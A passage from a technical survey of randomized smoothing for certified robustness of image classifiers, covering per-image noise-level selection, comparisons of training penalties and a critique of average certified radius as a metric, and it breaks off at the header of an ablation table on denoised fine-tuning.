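4. Stop when the range is narrow enough, and keep the training σ if it gives a larger radius.

Each step of the search halves the range of noise levels, so six steps starting from a range of 0.12 to 0.50 come within 0.006 of the peak. The six steps use 1,000 noisy copies each, which adds about 6% to a budget of 100,000. The search uses only the sign of the slope, which hardly changed once the estimate used more than 500 copies.

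For Gaussian-trained CIFAR-10 networks, QCRS raised the ACR from 0.270 to 0.400 at σ = 0.12, from 0.429 to 0.509 at σ = 0.25 and from 0.538 to 0.658 at σ = 0.5. Kung and Chen attribute most of the gain to images that had been stuck at the 3.8σ ceiling. They also applied the search to MACER networks:

| Training | ACR at the training σ | ACR with σ chosen per image |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.25 | 0.423 | 0.512 |
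| MACER, σ = 0.25 | 0.518 | 0.715 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 0.534 | 0.662 |
| MACER, σ = 0.5 | 0.669 | 0.786 |

At σ = 0.25, the penalty alone adds 0.095 to the certified radius and the search over σ alone adds 0.089, but together they add 0.292. The penalty brings many images to a radius of 0.95, the most that can be certified at this σ. Because the votes on these images are nearly unanimous, a larger σ then gives them larger radii. At σ = 0.5 this maximum is higher, and the combined gain is the sum of the two separate gains.

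### Why a free choice of σ voids the certificate

These radii do not describe a deployable classifier. The theorem compares the votes at x and x + δ under the same noise, but if the system chooses σ separately for each input, an attacker's perturbation can change σ.

Suppose the search picks σ = 0.5 for an image and cat wins 97.7% of the votes, for a radius of 1.0. An attacker then moves the image by 0.3. At σ = 0.5, cat is still guaranteed at least 91.9% of the votes, which gives a radius of 0.70. But the search runs again on the perturbed image, and the theorem doesn't rule out dog winning 99.9% of the votes at σ = 0.25, for a radius of 0.77. In that case the system selects σ = 0.25 and answers dog, even though the attacker stayed well inside the supposed radius of 1.0.

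The radius QCRS gives an image is valid for a classifier that uses that image's σ on every input. Kung and Chen acknowledge that deployment may require a constant σ. They point to an existing remedy that stores the images it has already certified and gives every new input near one of them that image's σ. This makes the answer depend on which inputs arrived earlier and prevents the system from processing inputs in parallel.

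### Dual Randomized Smoothing

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) removes the need for a memory by proving that the noise level σ only has to be constant near the input for the certificate to hold. If the chosen σ does not change within a distance R_σ of x, and the classifier at that σ has a certified radius R_c, then no perturbation shorter than the smaller of R_σ and R_c can change the answer. This is because the system behaves exactly like a classifier with one fixed σ within R_σ. Sun and colleagues also had the proofs checked in Lean.

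To guarantee R_σ, they treat the choice of σ as a classification problem and smooth it as well:

1. A second network, the variance estimator, labels noisy copies of the image with one of the candidate noise levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. These copies always use the same noise, σ_e = 1.0.
2. CERTIFY converts the estimator's votes into R_σ.
3. The classifier labels fresh copies at the winning noise level, and CERTIFY returns R_c.
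4. The certified radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

Each stage gets half of the permitted error probability of 0.001, which barely reduces the radius. With 100,000 copies, a vote share of 0.99 at σ = 1.0 gives a radius of 2.288 instead of 2.290.

The estimator learns from the classifier's radii on the training images, measured with only 100 noisy copies per noise level. Its training labels are soft because some wrong choices of noise level reduce the radius more than others. If the three levels give radii of 0, 1.6 and 0, the softmax of the radii puts a weight of 0.71 on the middle level. If the radii are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the weight is only 0.36, since the choice of level makes little difference.

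The classifier removes the noise from each copy with a diffusion model before labelling it, so one network can serve every σ. The table gives certified accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 copies. The fine-tuned version is the classifier after further training at the noise levels the estimator picks. Multiscale, a competing method from Jeong and Shin, uses the largest σ at which it can certify the image.

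| CIFAR-10 | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 1.75 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Dual, same classifier | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 |
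| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 5.3 |

The fine-tuned dual classifier beats Multiscale at every radius in the table except 0, and it beats a fixed σ of 1.0 everywhere. No fixed σ matches its combination of 70.5% at radius 0 and 6.7% at radius 2.0. But the fixed classifier at σ = 0.5, which had no fine-tuning, is still ahead by 2 to 4 points at every listed radius up to 1.25. On ImageNet the result is similar:

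| ImageNet | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |

The estimator probably limits the method's performance. It must identify the right noise level from images with σ = 1.0 noise, and a final radius of 1.0 requires 84% of its votes to agree. Dropping the 1.0 level on CIFAR-10 let the estimator work at σ_e = 0.5. Without fine-tuning, certified accuracy then rose from 69.3% to 78.4% at radius 0 and from 19.9% to 25.9% at radius 1.0, but certified accuracy was zero at radius 1.75 and above. Adding a fourth level, 0.75, lowered certified accuracy at every radius.

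Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing and 20.2 for Multiscale. Training on CIFAR-10 took only about 20 GPU-hours. On ImageNet, measuring the radii for the estimator's labels alone took 42 hours on 128 GPUs.

### What remains of the tuning

Sun and colleagues fine-tune the classifier with plain cross-entropy and no radius penalty. They penalise the estimator instead, because a small R_σ reduces the final radius even when the classifier's votes are decisive. The penalty is consistency regularisation, with λ = 40 on CIFAR-10 and λ = 10 on ImageNet. Each image has a factor, rescaled to between 0 and 1, that grows with the radius the classifier could certify. This keeps the estimator from using capacity on a large R_σ where a small R_c would make it useless.

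Raising λ made the estimator choose the best σ less often but left fewer images limited by R_σ. On CIFAR-10 with the original classifier, the penalty slightly lowered certified accuracy at small radii and raised it at large ones, and raising λ above 40 made little further difference. λ mattered more after fine-tuning. The method therefore still needs a λ that suits one noise level, which is now σ_e.

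Choosing σ separately for each image doesn't make penalties on the classifier redundant. The theorem allows a different network for each σ, and Sun and colleagues tried this with one network for σ = 0.25 and another for σ = 1.0. Replacing both with stronger networks improved the combined system, and the stronger network at σ = 1.0 came from their own 2024 work on training for large radii. Each network can have a penalty weight chosen for its own σ, and none has to work at all noise levels. Using a single classifier with a MACER-style penalty would create a new difficulty, because the factor λσ/2 would vary between images. With one λ, the penalty would be four times as strong for an image at σ = 1.0 as for an image at σ = 0.25 with the same scores.

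## Whether the gains hold at larger radii

Papers on training penalties usually summarize a method with one average certified radius (ACR) per noise level. ACR can rise through better certificates at large radii, higher accuracy at radius 0, or both. In a paper criticizing ACR at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Sun and colleagues compared six training methods radius by radius. On CIFAR-10, the five methods designed for robustness certify far more images than Gaussian training at large radii, but they label fewer images correctly at radius 0.

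### Six methods on CIFAR-10

All the classifiers compared are the usual 110-layer residual networks, certified with the standard budget at the noise level used to train them. Sun and colleagues used the original networks where these were public and otherwise retrained them with the published settings. For Gaussian training, they used four noisy copies per image, whereas earlier papers had used one. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

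| σ | Training | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 32.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.486 |
| 0.25 | MACER | 78.7 | 68.3 | 55.9 | 40.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.529 |
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 73.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 47.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.544 |
| 0.25 | Consistency | 75.8 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 46.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.547 |
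| 0.25 | SmoothMix | 77.1 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 45.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | CAT-RS | 76.3 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.562 |
| 0.5 | Gaussian | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.562 |
| 0.5 | MACER | 64.7 | 57.4 | 49.5 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 19.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.680 |
| 0.5 | SmoothAdv | 65.3 | 57.8 | 49.9 | 41.7 | 33.7 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.684 |
| 0.5 | Consistency | 64.1 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 42.9 | 35.9 | 22.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.716 |
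| 0.5 | SmoothMix | 60.6 | 55.2 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.738 |
| 0.5 | CAT-RS | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 44.6 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.757 |
| 1.0 | Gaussian | 51.5 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 29.4 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 0.534 |
| 1.0 | MACER | 39.5 | 36.9 | 34.6 | 31.7 | 28.9 | 23.8 | 18.6 | 13.8 | 0.760 |
| 1.0 | SmoothAdv | 43.7 | 40.3 | 36.9 | 33.8 | 30.5 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 13.4 | 0.790 |
| 1.0 | Consistency | 45.7 | 42.0 | 37.8 | 33.7 | 30.0 | 22.9 | 16.6 | 11.6 | 0.757 |
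| 1.0 | SmoothMix | 42.4 | 39.4 | 36.7 | 33.4 | 30.0 | 23.9 | 18.6 | 13.6 | 0.788 |
| 1.0 | CAT-RS | 43.2 | 40.2 | 37.2 | 34.3 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 19.3 | 14.2 | 0.815 |

The SmoothAdv and CAT-RS rows agree in every digit with the table Jeong and colleagues published in 2022. Recertifying a network with fresh noise would normally change a few of the last digits, so these rows are probably copies of the older results. The other four methods have new measurements.

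Gaussian training is the most accurate method at radius 0 at every noise level. Training for robustness also loses more accuracy as the noise increases. CAT-RS is 5.0 points below Gaussian training at σ = 0.25, 6.4 at σ = 0.5 and 8.3 at σ = 1.0.

### The best noise level for each radius

Someone who needs protection against perturbations of a known length can choose the noise level that suits that length, so the fairest comparison for them uses each method's best result over the three noise levels. The table shows these results for Gaussian training, the two plain penalties (MACER and consistency regularisation), and all five robust methods together.

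| Radius | Gaussian | Better of the two penalties | Best of all five | Gain of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 78.7 | −2.6 |
| 0.25 | 66.7 | 68.3 | 68.3 | +1.6 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 57.5 | 58.8 | +8.8 |
| 0.75 | 34.0 | 46.0 | 48.2 | +14.2 |
| 1.0 | 23.8 | 35.9 | 38.5 | +14.7 |
| 1.5 | 13.1 | 23.8 | 27.1 | +14.0 |
| 2.0 | 6.0 | 18.6 | 19.3 | +13.3 |
| 2.5 | 2.3 | 13.8 | 14.2 | +11.9 |

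The gain reaches about 15 points at radius 1.0 and shrinks only slowly after that. Relative to Gaussian training, it keeps growing, from a factor of 1.2 at radius 0.5 to 3.2 at radius 2.0 and 6 at radius 2.5. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of each figure is at most 0.5 points, so sampling error cannot explain these gains. CAT-RS has the best result at every radius from 0.5 up, but the plain penalties, which need no adversarial search, are within 4 points of it everywhere.

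No single classifier achieves all the figures in a column. The CAT-RS network that certifies 19.3% of images at radius 2.0 labels only 43.2% correctly at radius 0. That is 8 points lower than Gaussian training at the same noise level and about half the accuracy of Gaussian training at σ = 0.25. Choosing the noise level separately for each input recovers part of this loss.

### How much the baseline explains

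The early papers trained the Gaussian baseline on one noisy copy of each image and the robust methods on two to sixteen, which gave the robust methods an advantage unrelated to the penalties.

The table compares ACRs on CIFAR-10. The one-copy figures come from Jeong and colleagues, the others from Sun and colleagues.

| σ | Gaussian, one copy | Gaussian, four copies | Consistency | Share of the gain that survives |
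|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.424 | 0.486 | 0.547 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.716 | 81% |
| 1.0 | 0.511 | 0.534 | 0.757 | 91% |

Half of the penalty's apparent gain disappears at σ = 0.25, but almost all of it remains at σ = 1.0. These are single training runs, and chance may account for some of the baseline's improvement. Jeong and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.011 in the ACR of Gaussian training across five seeds at σ = 0.5. A Gaussian baseline with two copies, the exact counterpart of consistency regularisation, would probably fall between the two columns.

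Extra copies also account for much of the gain at small radii but very little at large ones. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, they raise the baseline from 42.2% to 50.0%, and consistency regularisation reaches 57.5%, so they account for about half of the 15-point gain. At σ = 0.5 and radius 1.0, they account for 1.7 of 13.9 points. At σ = 1.0 and radius 2.0, the baseline certifies 6.6% of images with one copy and 6.0% with four, against 16.6% with the penalty.

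Comparison with the four-copy baseline also shows a loss of accuracy at radius 0 that was not apparent in the early papers. At σ = 0.25, consistency regularisation seemed to lose less than 1 point against the one-copy baseline, and MACER seemed to gain 3. Against the four-copy baseline, they lose 5.5 and 2.6 points respectively.

One early baseline erred in the other direction. At σ = 1.0, *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* gives Gaussian training an ACR of 0.542 and a certified accuracy of 10.0% at radius 2.0, while Jeong and colleagues reported 0.511 and 6.6% two years later. All ten nonzero certified accuracies in the 2020 row are multiples of 0.2 points. A test on 500 images always gives such figures, while a test on 10,000 would do so about once in a thousand times. The row for SmoothAdv's default configuration at this noise level has the same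 pattern, so both rows probably come from 500 images, although the paper states that it used the full test set. With the later baseline, consistency regularisation improves ACR at σ = 1.0 by 48% instead of 39%.

### ImageNet and other datasets

The ImageNet comparison by Sun and colleagues covers fewer methods and leaves out MACER. At σ = 0.25, SmoothAdv is the only earlier robust method. Taking the best noise level at each radius again gives, in percent:

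| Radius | Gaussian | Best earlier method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7 | 65.3 | −1.4 |
| 0.5 | 49.4 | 55.5 | +6.1 |
| 1.0 | 37.2 | 44.0 | +6.8 |
| 1.5 | 28.6 | 37.8 | +9.2 |
| 2.0 | 19.4 | 26.9 | +7.5 |
| 2.5 | 14.8 | 24.6 | +9.8 |
| 3.0 | 12.2 | 20.4 | +8.2 |
| 3.5 | 9.0 | 17.0 | +8.0 |

These results use the usual sample of 500 certified images, which gives each figure a standard error of about 2 points. If the errors of two methods were independent, the difference between them would have a standard error of 2 to 3 points. The gains from radius 0.5 upwards are about two to four times that size. The true uncertainty is probably smaller because all methods are tested on the same images, but picking the best of several methods at each radius slightly inflates the middle column. The gain at large radii is solid, while the loss at radius 0 is too small to establish.

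Consistency regularisation, the only plain penalty in this comparison, gains 5 to 7 points at every radius from 1.0 upwards. The ranking of the robust methods is much less certain. CAT-RS leads SmoothMix by 0.024 in ACR at σ = 1.0, but at most radii they are within 2 points of each other. The Gaussian baseline's ACRs of 0.733 and 0.875 come from the 2020 comparison, and none of these papers reports a four-copy version. The other methods used only one or two copies on ImageNet, so the mismatch in copies is smaller than on CIFAR-10.

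Jeong and colleagues ran comparisons with the older Gaussian baseline on three more datasets. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at radius 0 and at a large radius.

| Dataset | σ | Radius | Gaussian | MACER | Consistency | CAT-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 0 | 96.3 | 91.6 | 95.0 | 93.2 |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 2.5 | 10.9 | 20.0 | 20.3 | 30.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.0 | 0 | 79.0 | 74.1 | 75.5 | 73.8 |
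| Fashion-MNIST | 1.0 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 27.4 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 0 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 24.3 | 35.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 11.5 |

Every method certifies more images at the large radius on all three datasets. However, a penalty weight can transfer badly between datasets. On CIFAR-100, consistency regularisation kept its CIFAR-10 weight of 10 and lost a third of its accuracy at radius 0.

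### Fewer images in the middle

Each radius requires a particular vote probability, so the certified accuracies also show how the vote probabilities are distributed. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the differences between successive columns for radii 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 give the percentage of test images in each band of vote probability.

| Vote probability of the correct class | Gaussian | MACER | Consistency | CAT-RS |
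|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 31.3 | 35.3 | 35.9 | 37.7 |
| 0.5 to 0.84 | 23.0 | 15.2 | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| 0.84 to 0.977 | 22.0 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 12.0 |
| 0.977 to 0.9987 | 14.3 | 14.8 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| above 0.9987 | 9.4 | 19.2 | 22.6 | 27.1 |

Compared with Gaussian training, CAT-RS nearly triples the share of images with almost unanimous votes and halves the share with a vote fraction between 0.5 and 0.977. It also misclassifies roughly one more image for every three it adds to the almost unanimous group.

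Sun and colleagues plotted the full distributions and found that, at all three noise levels and on ImageNet, the robust methods have more images than Gaussian training with vote probabilities near 0 and near 1. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian training has the largest share of images above any threshold between 0.5 and about 0.65. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns some difficult faces.

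The gradient measurements that showed that Gaussian training emphasizes hard inputs also cover four of the robust methods. The table gives the average gradient size at σ = 0.5.

| Training | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | Easy ÷ hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 10.10 | 22.67 | 0.45 |
| Consistency | 14.99 | 19.32 | 0.78 |
| SmoothMix | 11.72 | 11.79 | 0.99 |
| SmoothAdv | 5.60 | 5.62 | 1.00 |
| CAT-RS | 30.45 | 7.12 | 4.28 |

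All four robust methods shift the weight towards easy inputs, and CAT-RS, which has the highest ACR, shifts it most. These weights are averages per image, and there are more easy images than hard ones. If training images split between easy and hard as test images do, the two groups have about equal total weight under Gaussian training, while under CAT-RS the easy group has about seven times as much as the hard group. The measure is only a rough guide to what a network learns, since it ignores the direction of the gradients. It also doesn't track ACR closely, since consistency regularisation has a lower ratio than SmoothAdv but a higher ACR.

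### Why ACR hides the loss

The first argument against ACR concerns a classifier that returns the same class for every image. Its vote probability is always 1, so every image of that class gets the largest radius the certification budget N allows. If the class is the most common of K classes, the ACR is at least

(σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)),

which grows without limit as N grows. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a balanced two-class dataset at σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One classifier always returns the same class and is wrong on half the images. The other gives the correct class 90% of the votes on every image and is never wrong. The first three rows are theirs, and the last applies the same formulas to the standard budget.

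| Noisy copies N | ACR, always one class | ACR, always 90% of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The ranking changes twice between 50 and 200 copies. Above 200, the useless classifier always wins.

The problem is mostly theoretical with more classes. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, a constant classifier has an ACR of 0.38 with 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and it would need about 150 million to overtake Gaussian training.

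The second argument applies at ordinary budgets and concerns the steep growth of Φ⁻¹ near 1, which MACER limits with a cap during training. The slope of the radius is σ times the slope of Φ⁻¹, so it rises from about 2.5σ at p_A = 0.5 to roughly 3,600σ at 0.99993, the largest lower bound that 100,000 copies can give. Sun and colleagues describe the slope near 0.5 as close to zero, but it is zero only below 0.5, where an image has no certified radius. They are right, however, that at σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76.

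This steepness is a property of the certificate, and the added radius is real. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 also means eliminating nine tenths of the remaining errors, which Sun and colleagues grant is not necessarily easy. The fault specific to ACR is that it lets large radii on some images offset wrong answers on others. At σ = 1.0, increasing one image's radius from 0.5 to 3.5 offsets misclassifying six other images that each had a radius of 0.5.

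Researchers have nevertheless used average certified radius (ACR) to judge which methods count as progress. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on randomized smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them customised the base classifier and claimed the best results to date. Seven of those ten based that claim on ACR alone, without improving at every radius.

### Training on the easy images only

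If ACR rewards easy inputs, a method that openly favours them should do well. Sun and colleagues tested this by making three changes to Gaussian training, after a warm-up of 60 or 70 epochs on CIFAR-10:

1. They discarded every training image whose correct class won less than 40% of the votes, or 50% at σ = 0.25. This left 91% of the images at σ = 0.25, 80% at σ = 0.5 and 58% at σ = 1.0.
2. Every ten epochs they estimated each remaining image's certified radius from 16 noisy copies and sampled images with a larger radius more often, up to about 1.6 times as often as the rest.
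3. For each noisy copy that the network labelled correctly, they changed the noise step by step until the network made a mistake or the steps ran out. They kept the length of the noise vector fixed, which makes the new noise exactly as probable as the old. Copies that the network already got wrong stayed as they were.

The resulting ACRs were 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 at the three noise levels, against 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS. Over three further training runs, the means were 0.561, 0.759 and 0.843. The recipe therefore ties with CAT-RS at the first two noise levels and clearly leads only at σ = 1.0. On ImageNet, the recipe without the second change achieved 95%, 96% and 85% of the best earlier method's ACR gain over Gaussian training.

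This is a good argument against ACR, because a method that discards 42% of the training images at σ = 1.0 should not set a record on a measure of general robustness. But the recipe also improved certified accuracy at large radii. Taking the best result across noise levels at each radius, it reached 38.9% at radius 1.0, 20.6% at radius 2.0 and 16.1% at radius 2.5, all above CAT-RS. Sun and colleagues say that their recipe and earlier methods do improve certified accuracy at large radii, and that the field has made progress. They also used the recipe to train the stronger network at σ = 1.0 in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*.

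The ablation study also complicates the idea that favouring easy images must sacrifice hard ones. The table compares four versions at σ = 0.5, using the four-copy baseline. (The ablation's own baseline at this noise level is the older one-copy network, which makes each change look more effective than it is.)

| Training, σ = 0.5 | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
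| Gaussian, four copies | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 0.562 |
| Discarding and reweighting | 68.5 | 51.0 | 32.4 | 16.7 | 0.672 |
| Noise search only | 63.4 | 49.1 | 34.5 | 22.1 | 0.701 |
| All three | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 | 0.760 |

Discarding and reweighting raise certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by 9 points with almost no loss at radius 0, even though discarding removes a fifth of the training images. The noise search does lower accuracy at radius 0, and the number of search steps controls the trade-off with certified accuracy at larger radii. Going from two steps to ten lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 66.2% to 54.1% and raised certified accuracy at radius 1.75 from 14.5% to 24.6%. With two steps, the recipe beat MACER at every radius.

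At σ = 1.0, discarding and reweighting lose 2.7 points at radius 0, but they beat the four-copy baseline at every other radius and consistency regularisation at every radius up to 1.25. These results make them a demanding baseline for a penalty, since they need no extra loss term or adversarial search.

### What to report instead of ACR

Sun and colleagues propose two replacements. When the certification budget and α are fixed, they recommend reporting the best certified accuracy over noise levels at each radius, which some papers already did. This avoids weighing accuracy at one radius against accuracy at another, and it suits a user with a fixed threat in mind. But the best figures at different radii usually belong to different classifiers, so they understate how much accuracy a single deployed network loses at some radii in exchange for gains at others.

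When the budget varies, they recommend publishing the distribution of p_A, estimated with about 100,000 copies. One network is then better than another only if it has a larger share of images above every threshold from 0.5 to 1. The distribution yields certified accuracy for any budget without running the network again. Take radius 0.5 at σ = 1.0 with only 100 copies and α = 0.01:

1. The radius formula requires a lower bound on p_A of Φ(0.5) = 0.69.
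2. With 100 copies, an image needs a true p_A of about 0.81 to reach that bound.
3. For the network from their recipe, 31.6% of test images have a p_A of at least 0.81, so this is the expected certified accuracy. With 100,000 copies it is 36.5%.

The conversion also works backwards, from published curves of certified accuracy to the distribution of p_A.

This stricter standard often cannot rank two methods. On CIFAR-10, CAT-RS beats MACER and SmoothMix at every radius when σ = 1.0, and it beats SmoothAdv and consistency regularisation at every radius when σ = 0.25. But at any noise level, no robust method in the comparison beats Gaussian training at every radius, because Gaussian training is still the best where p_A is low. Like ACR, both replacements also stay the same when the correct class's share of the votes on an image rises from 10% to 45%, although the network has come much closer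 to labelling that image correctly.

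## Penalties on classifiers that use denoisers or pretraining

The methods described so far train a network to recognise noisy images. Denoised smoothing hands that job to a second network, a denoiser, which removes the noise from each copy before a classifier trained on clean images labels the result:

f(x + δ) = classifier(denoise(x + δ)).

The certificate stays the same because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. The classifier can therefore be any strong pretrained network. The vote probabilities then depend on how accurately the denoiser restores the image and how well the classifier handles the denoiser's errors.

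### From custom denoisers to diffusion models

Salman, Sun and colleagues introduced the method in 2020. They trained their best denoisers with a loss that compared the classifier's prediction on the denoised image with its prediction on the clean one. The method therefore included a penalty on noisy predictions from the start, but the penalty trained the denoiser and left the classifier unchanged. On ImageNet, the method certified 33% of images at radius 0.5, well below the 49% certified with Gaussian training.

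Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise of every strength. Such a model expects inputs of the form √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise, where α falls as the noise gets stronger. For each noisy copy the method does the following:

1. Find the noise setting at which (1 − α)/α equals σ².
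2. Multiply the noisy copy by √α, which puts it in the expected form.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate.

Image generation repeats the denoising step hundreds of times and adds a little fresh noise each time. Doing this before classification is harmful because it adds details that the original image never had. A single step gives a blurrier but more faithful picture.

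Training on many noise levels explains much of the diffusion model's improvement over custom denoisers. When Carlini and colleagues trained a diffusion model on σ = 0.5 alone, a pretrained classifier correctly labelled 60.1% of CIFAR-10 images denoised at that noise level. Training on three noise levels raised this to 68.1%, and training on the full range raised it to 72.3%.

On ImageNet, the combination certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5 without any new training, but at radius 3.0 it certified 13.1%, compared with 20% for SmoothAdv. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under heavy noise the diffusion model adds features of a wrong class, and the classifier then confidently predicts that class.

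### Fine-tuning without a penalty

A penalty's benefit has to be judged against what ordinary fine-tuning achieves. Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers on denoised CIFAR-10 images with plain cross-entropy, which is Gaussian training applied to the denoiser's output. They used a 36-million-parameter Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 and an 87-million-parameter vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on a much larger image collection. The table gives the best certified accuracy over three noise levels, in percent.

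| Classifier | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 83.8 | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| ViT | 88.1 | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | 85.9 | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| ViT, fine-tuned | 91.2 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

Without fine-tuning, the ViT leads by 4 to 7 points. With fine-tuning, its lead is 5 points at radius 0 and disappears by radius 0.75. Extra data and a larger network therefore help mainly at small radii, at least on CIFAR-10, while fine-tuning the smaller network adds 10 points at radius 1.0. The ViT differs in both size and data, so their effects can't be separated from this table.

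### Training on the denoiser's worst errors

A diffusion model removes noise by predicting it. If ε is the true noise in units of σ and ε̂ the prediction, the denoised image is

x̂ = x + σ · (ε − ε̂).

The classifier sees the clean image plus σ times the prediction error, so its inputs drift away from the images on which it learned. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, fine-tune the classifier on noise chosen to make this drift as harmful as possible. For each image they minimise

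max over ε of −log z_y(x̂(ε)).

Finding the true maximum is infeasible, so in practice the method draws random noise, moves every coordinate by 0.1σ in the direction that increases the loss, denoises the result and trains on it. This harder noise replaces the random noise, so there is no separate penalty term and no λ. Over the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, the step has a length of 5.5σ, which is longer than any radius that certification can return.

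Their experiment separates the effect of this loss from that of ordinary fine-tuning, because every row uses the same denoiser and 110-layer classifier. The figures are again the best over three noise levels.

| CIFAR-10 training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 78.4 | 45.2 | 23.0 | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| Random noise | 79.0 | 57.0 | 42.8 | 30.2 | 23.0 |
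| Worst-case noise | 76.4 | 62.8 | 46.6 | 36.0 | 27.2 |

At radius 1.0, fine-tuning on random noise raises certified accuracy by about 20 points, and the worst-case search adds another 4. At radius 0, the search lowers accuracy by 2.6 points, but it raised accuracy at that radius when σ = 0.5, so this loss is uncertain. The test used only 500 images, but the gains at radii of 0.5 and above are consistent and probably real.

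On 100 ImageNet test images, worst-case noise raised certified accuracy from 68% to 74% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 29% at radius 3.0, but by only one point, or one image, at radius 2.0.

The ACRs in this paper need converting because, judging by the certified accuracies, they seem to be averages over correctly classified images only. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 they are 1.122 for worst-case noise and 1.055 for random noise, far above anything else at that noise level. Counting the misclassified images as zero gives about 0.84 and 0.77. At σ = 0.25 the corrected gain is only about 0.01.

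### Penalising only images that survive denoising

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, start from the opposite worry. If the denoiser has turned a dog into a cat, training the classifier to answer "dog" teaches it something false. Their method, FT-CADIS, adapts CAT-RS to denoised images. It treats a denoised copy as spoiled if the classifier gets it wrong, and uses the loss

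L = (1/M) · Σ (cross-entropy on the correctly labelled copies) + λ · 1{all M copies correct} · L_adv.

L_adv applies CAT-RS's search for the worst shifted copy to the denoised images. Its target is the noise-averaged output over the M copies instead of another network's votes. As in CAT-RS, the loss always includes at least the easiest copy.

The most useful ablation changes only the loss and keeps the denoiser, pretrained classifier and data fixed. It uses 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at σ = 1.0.

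| Loss | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
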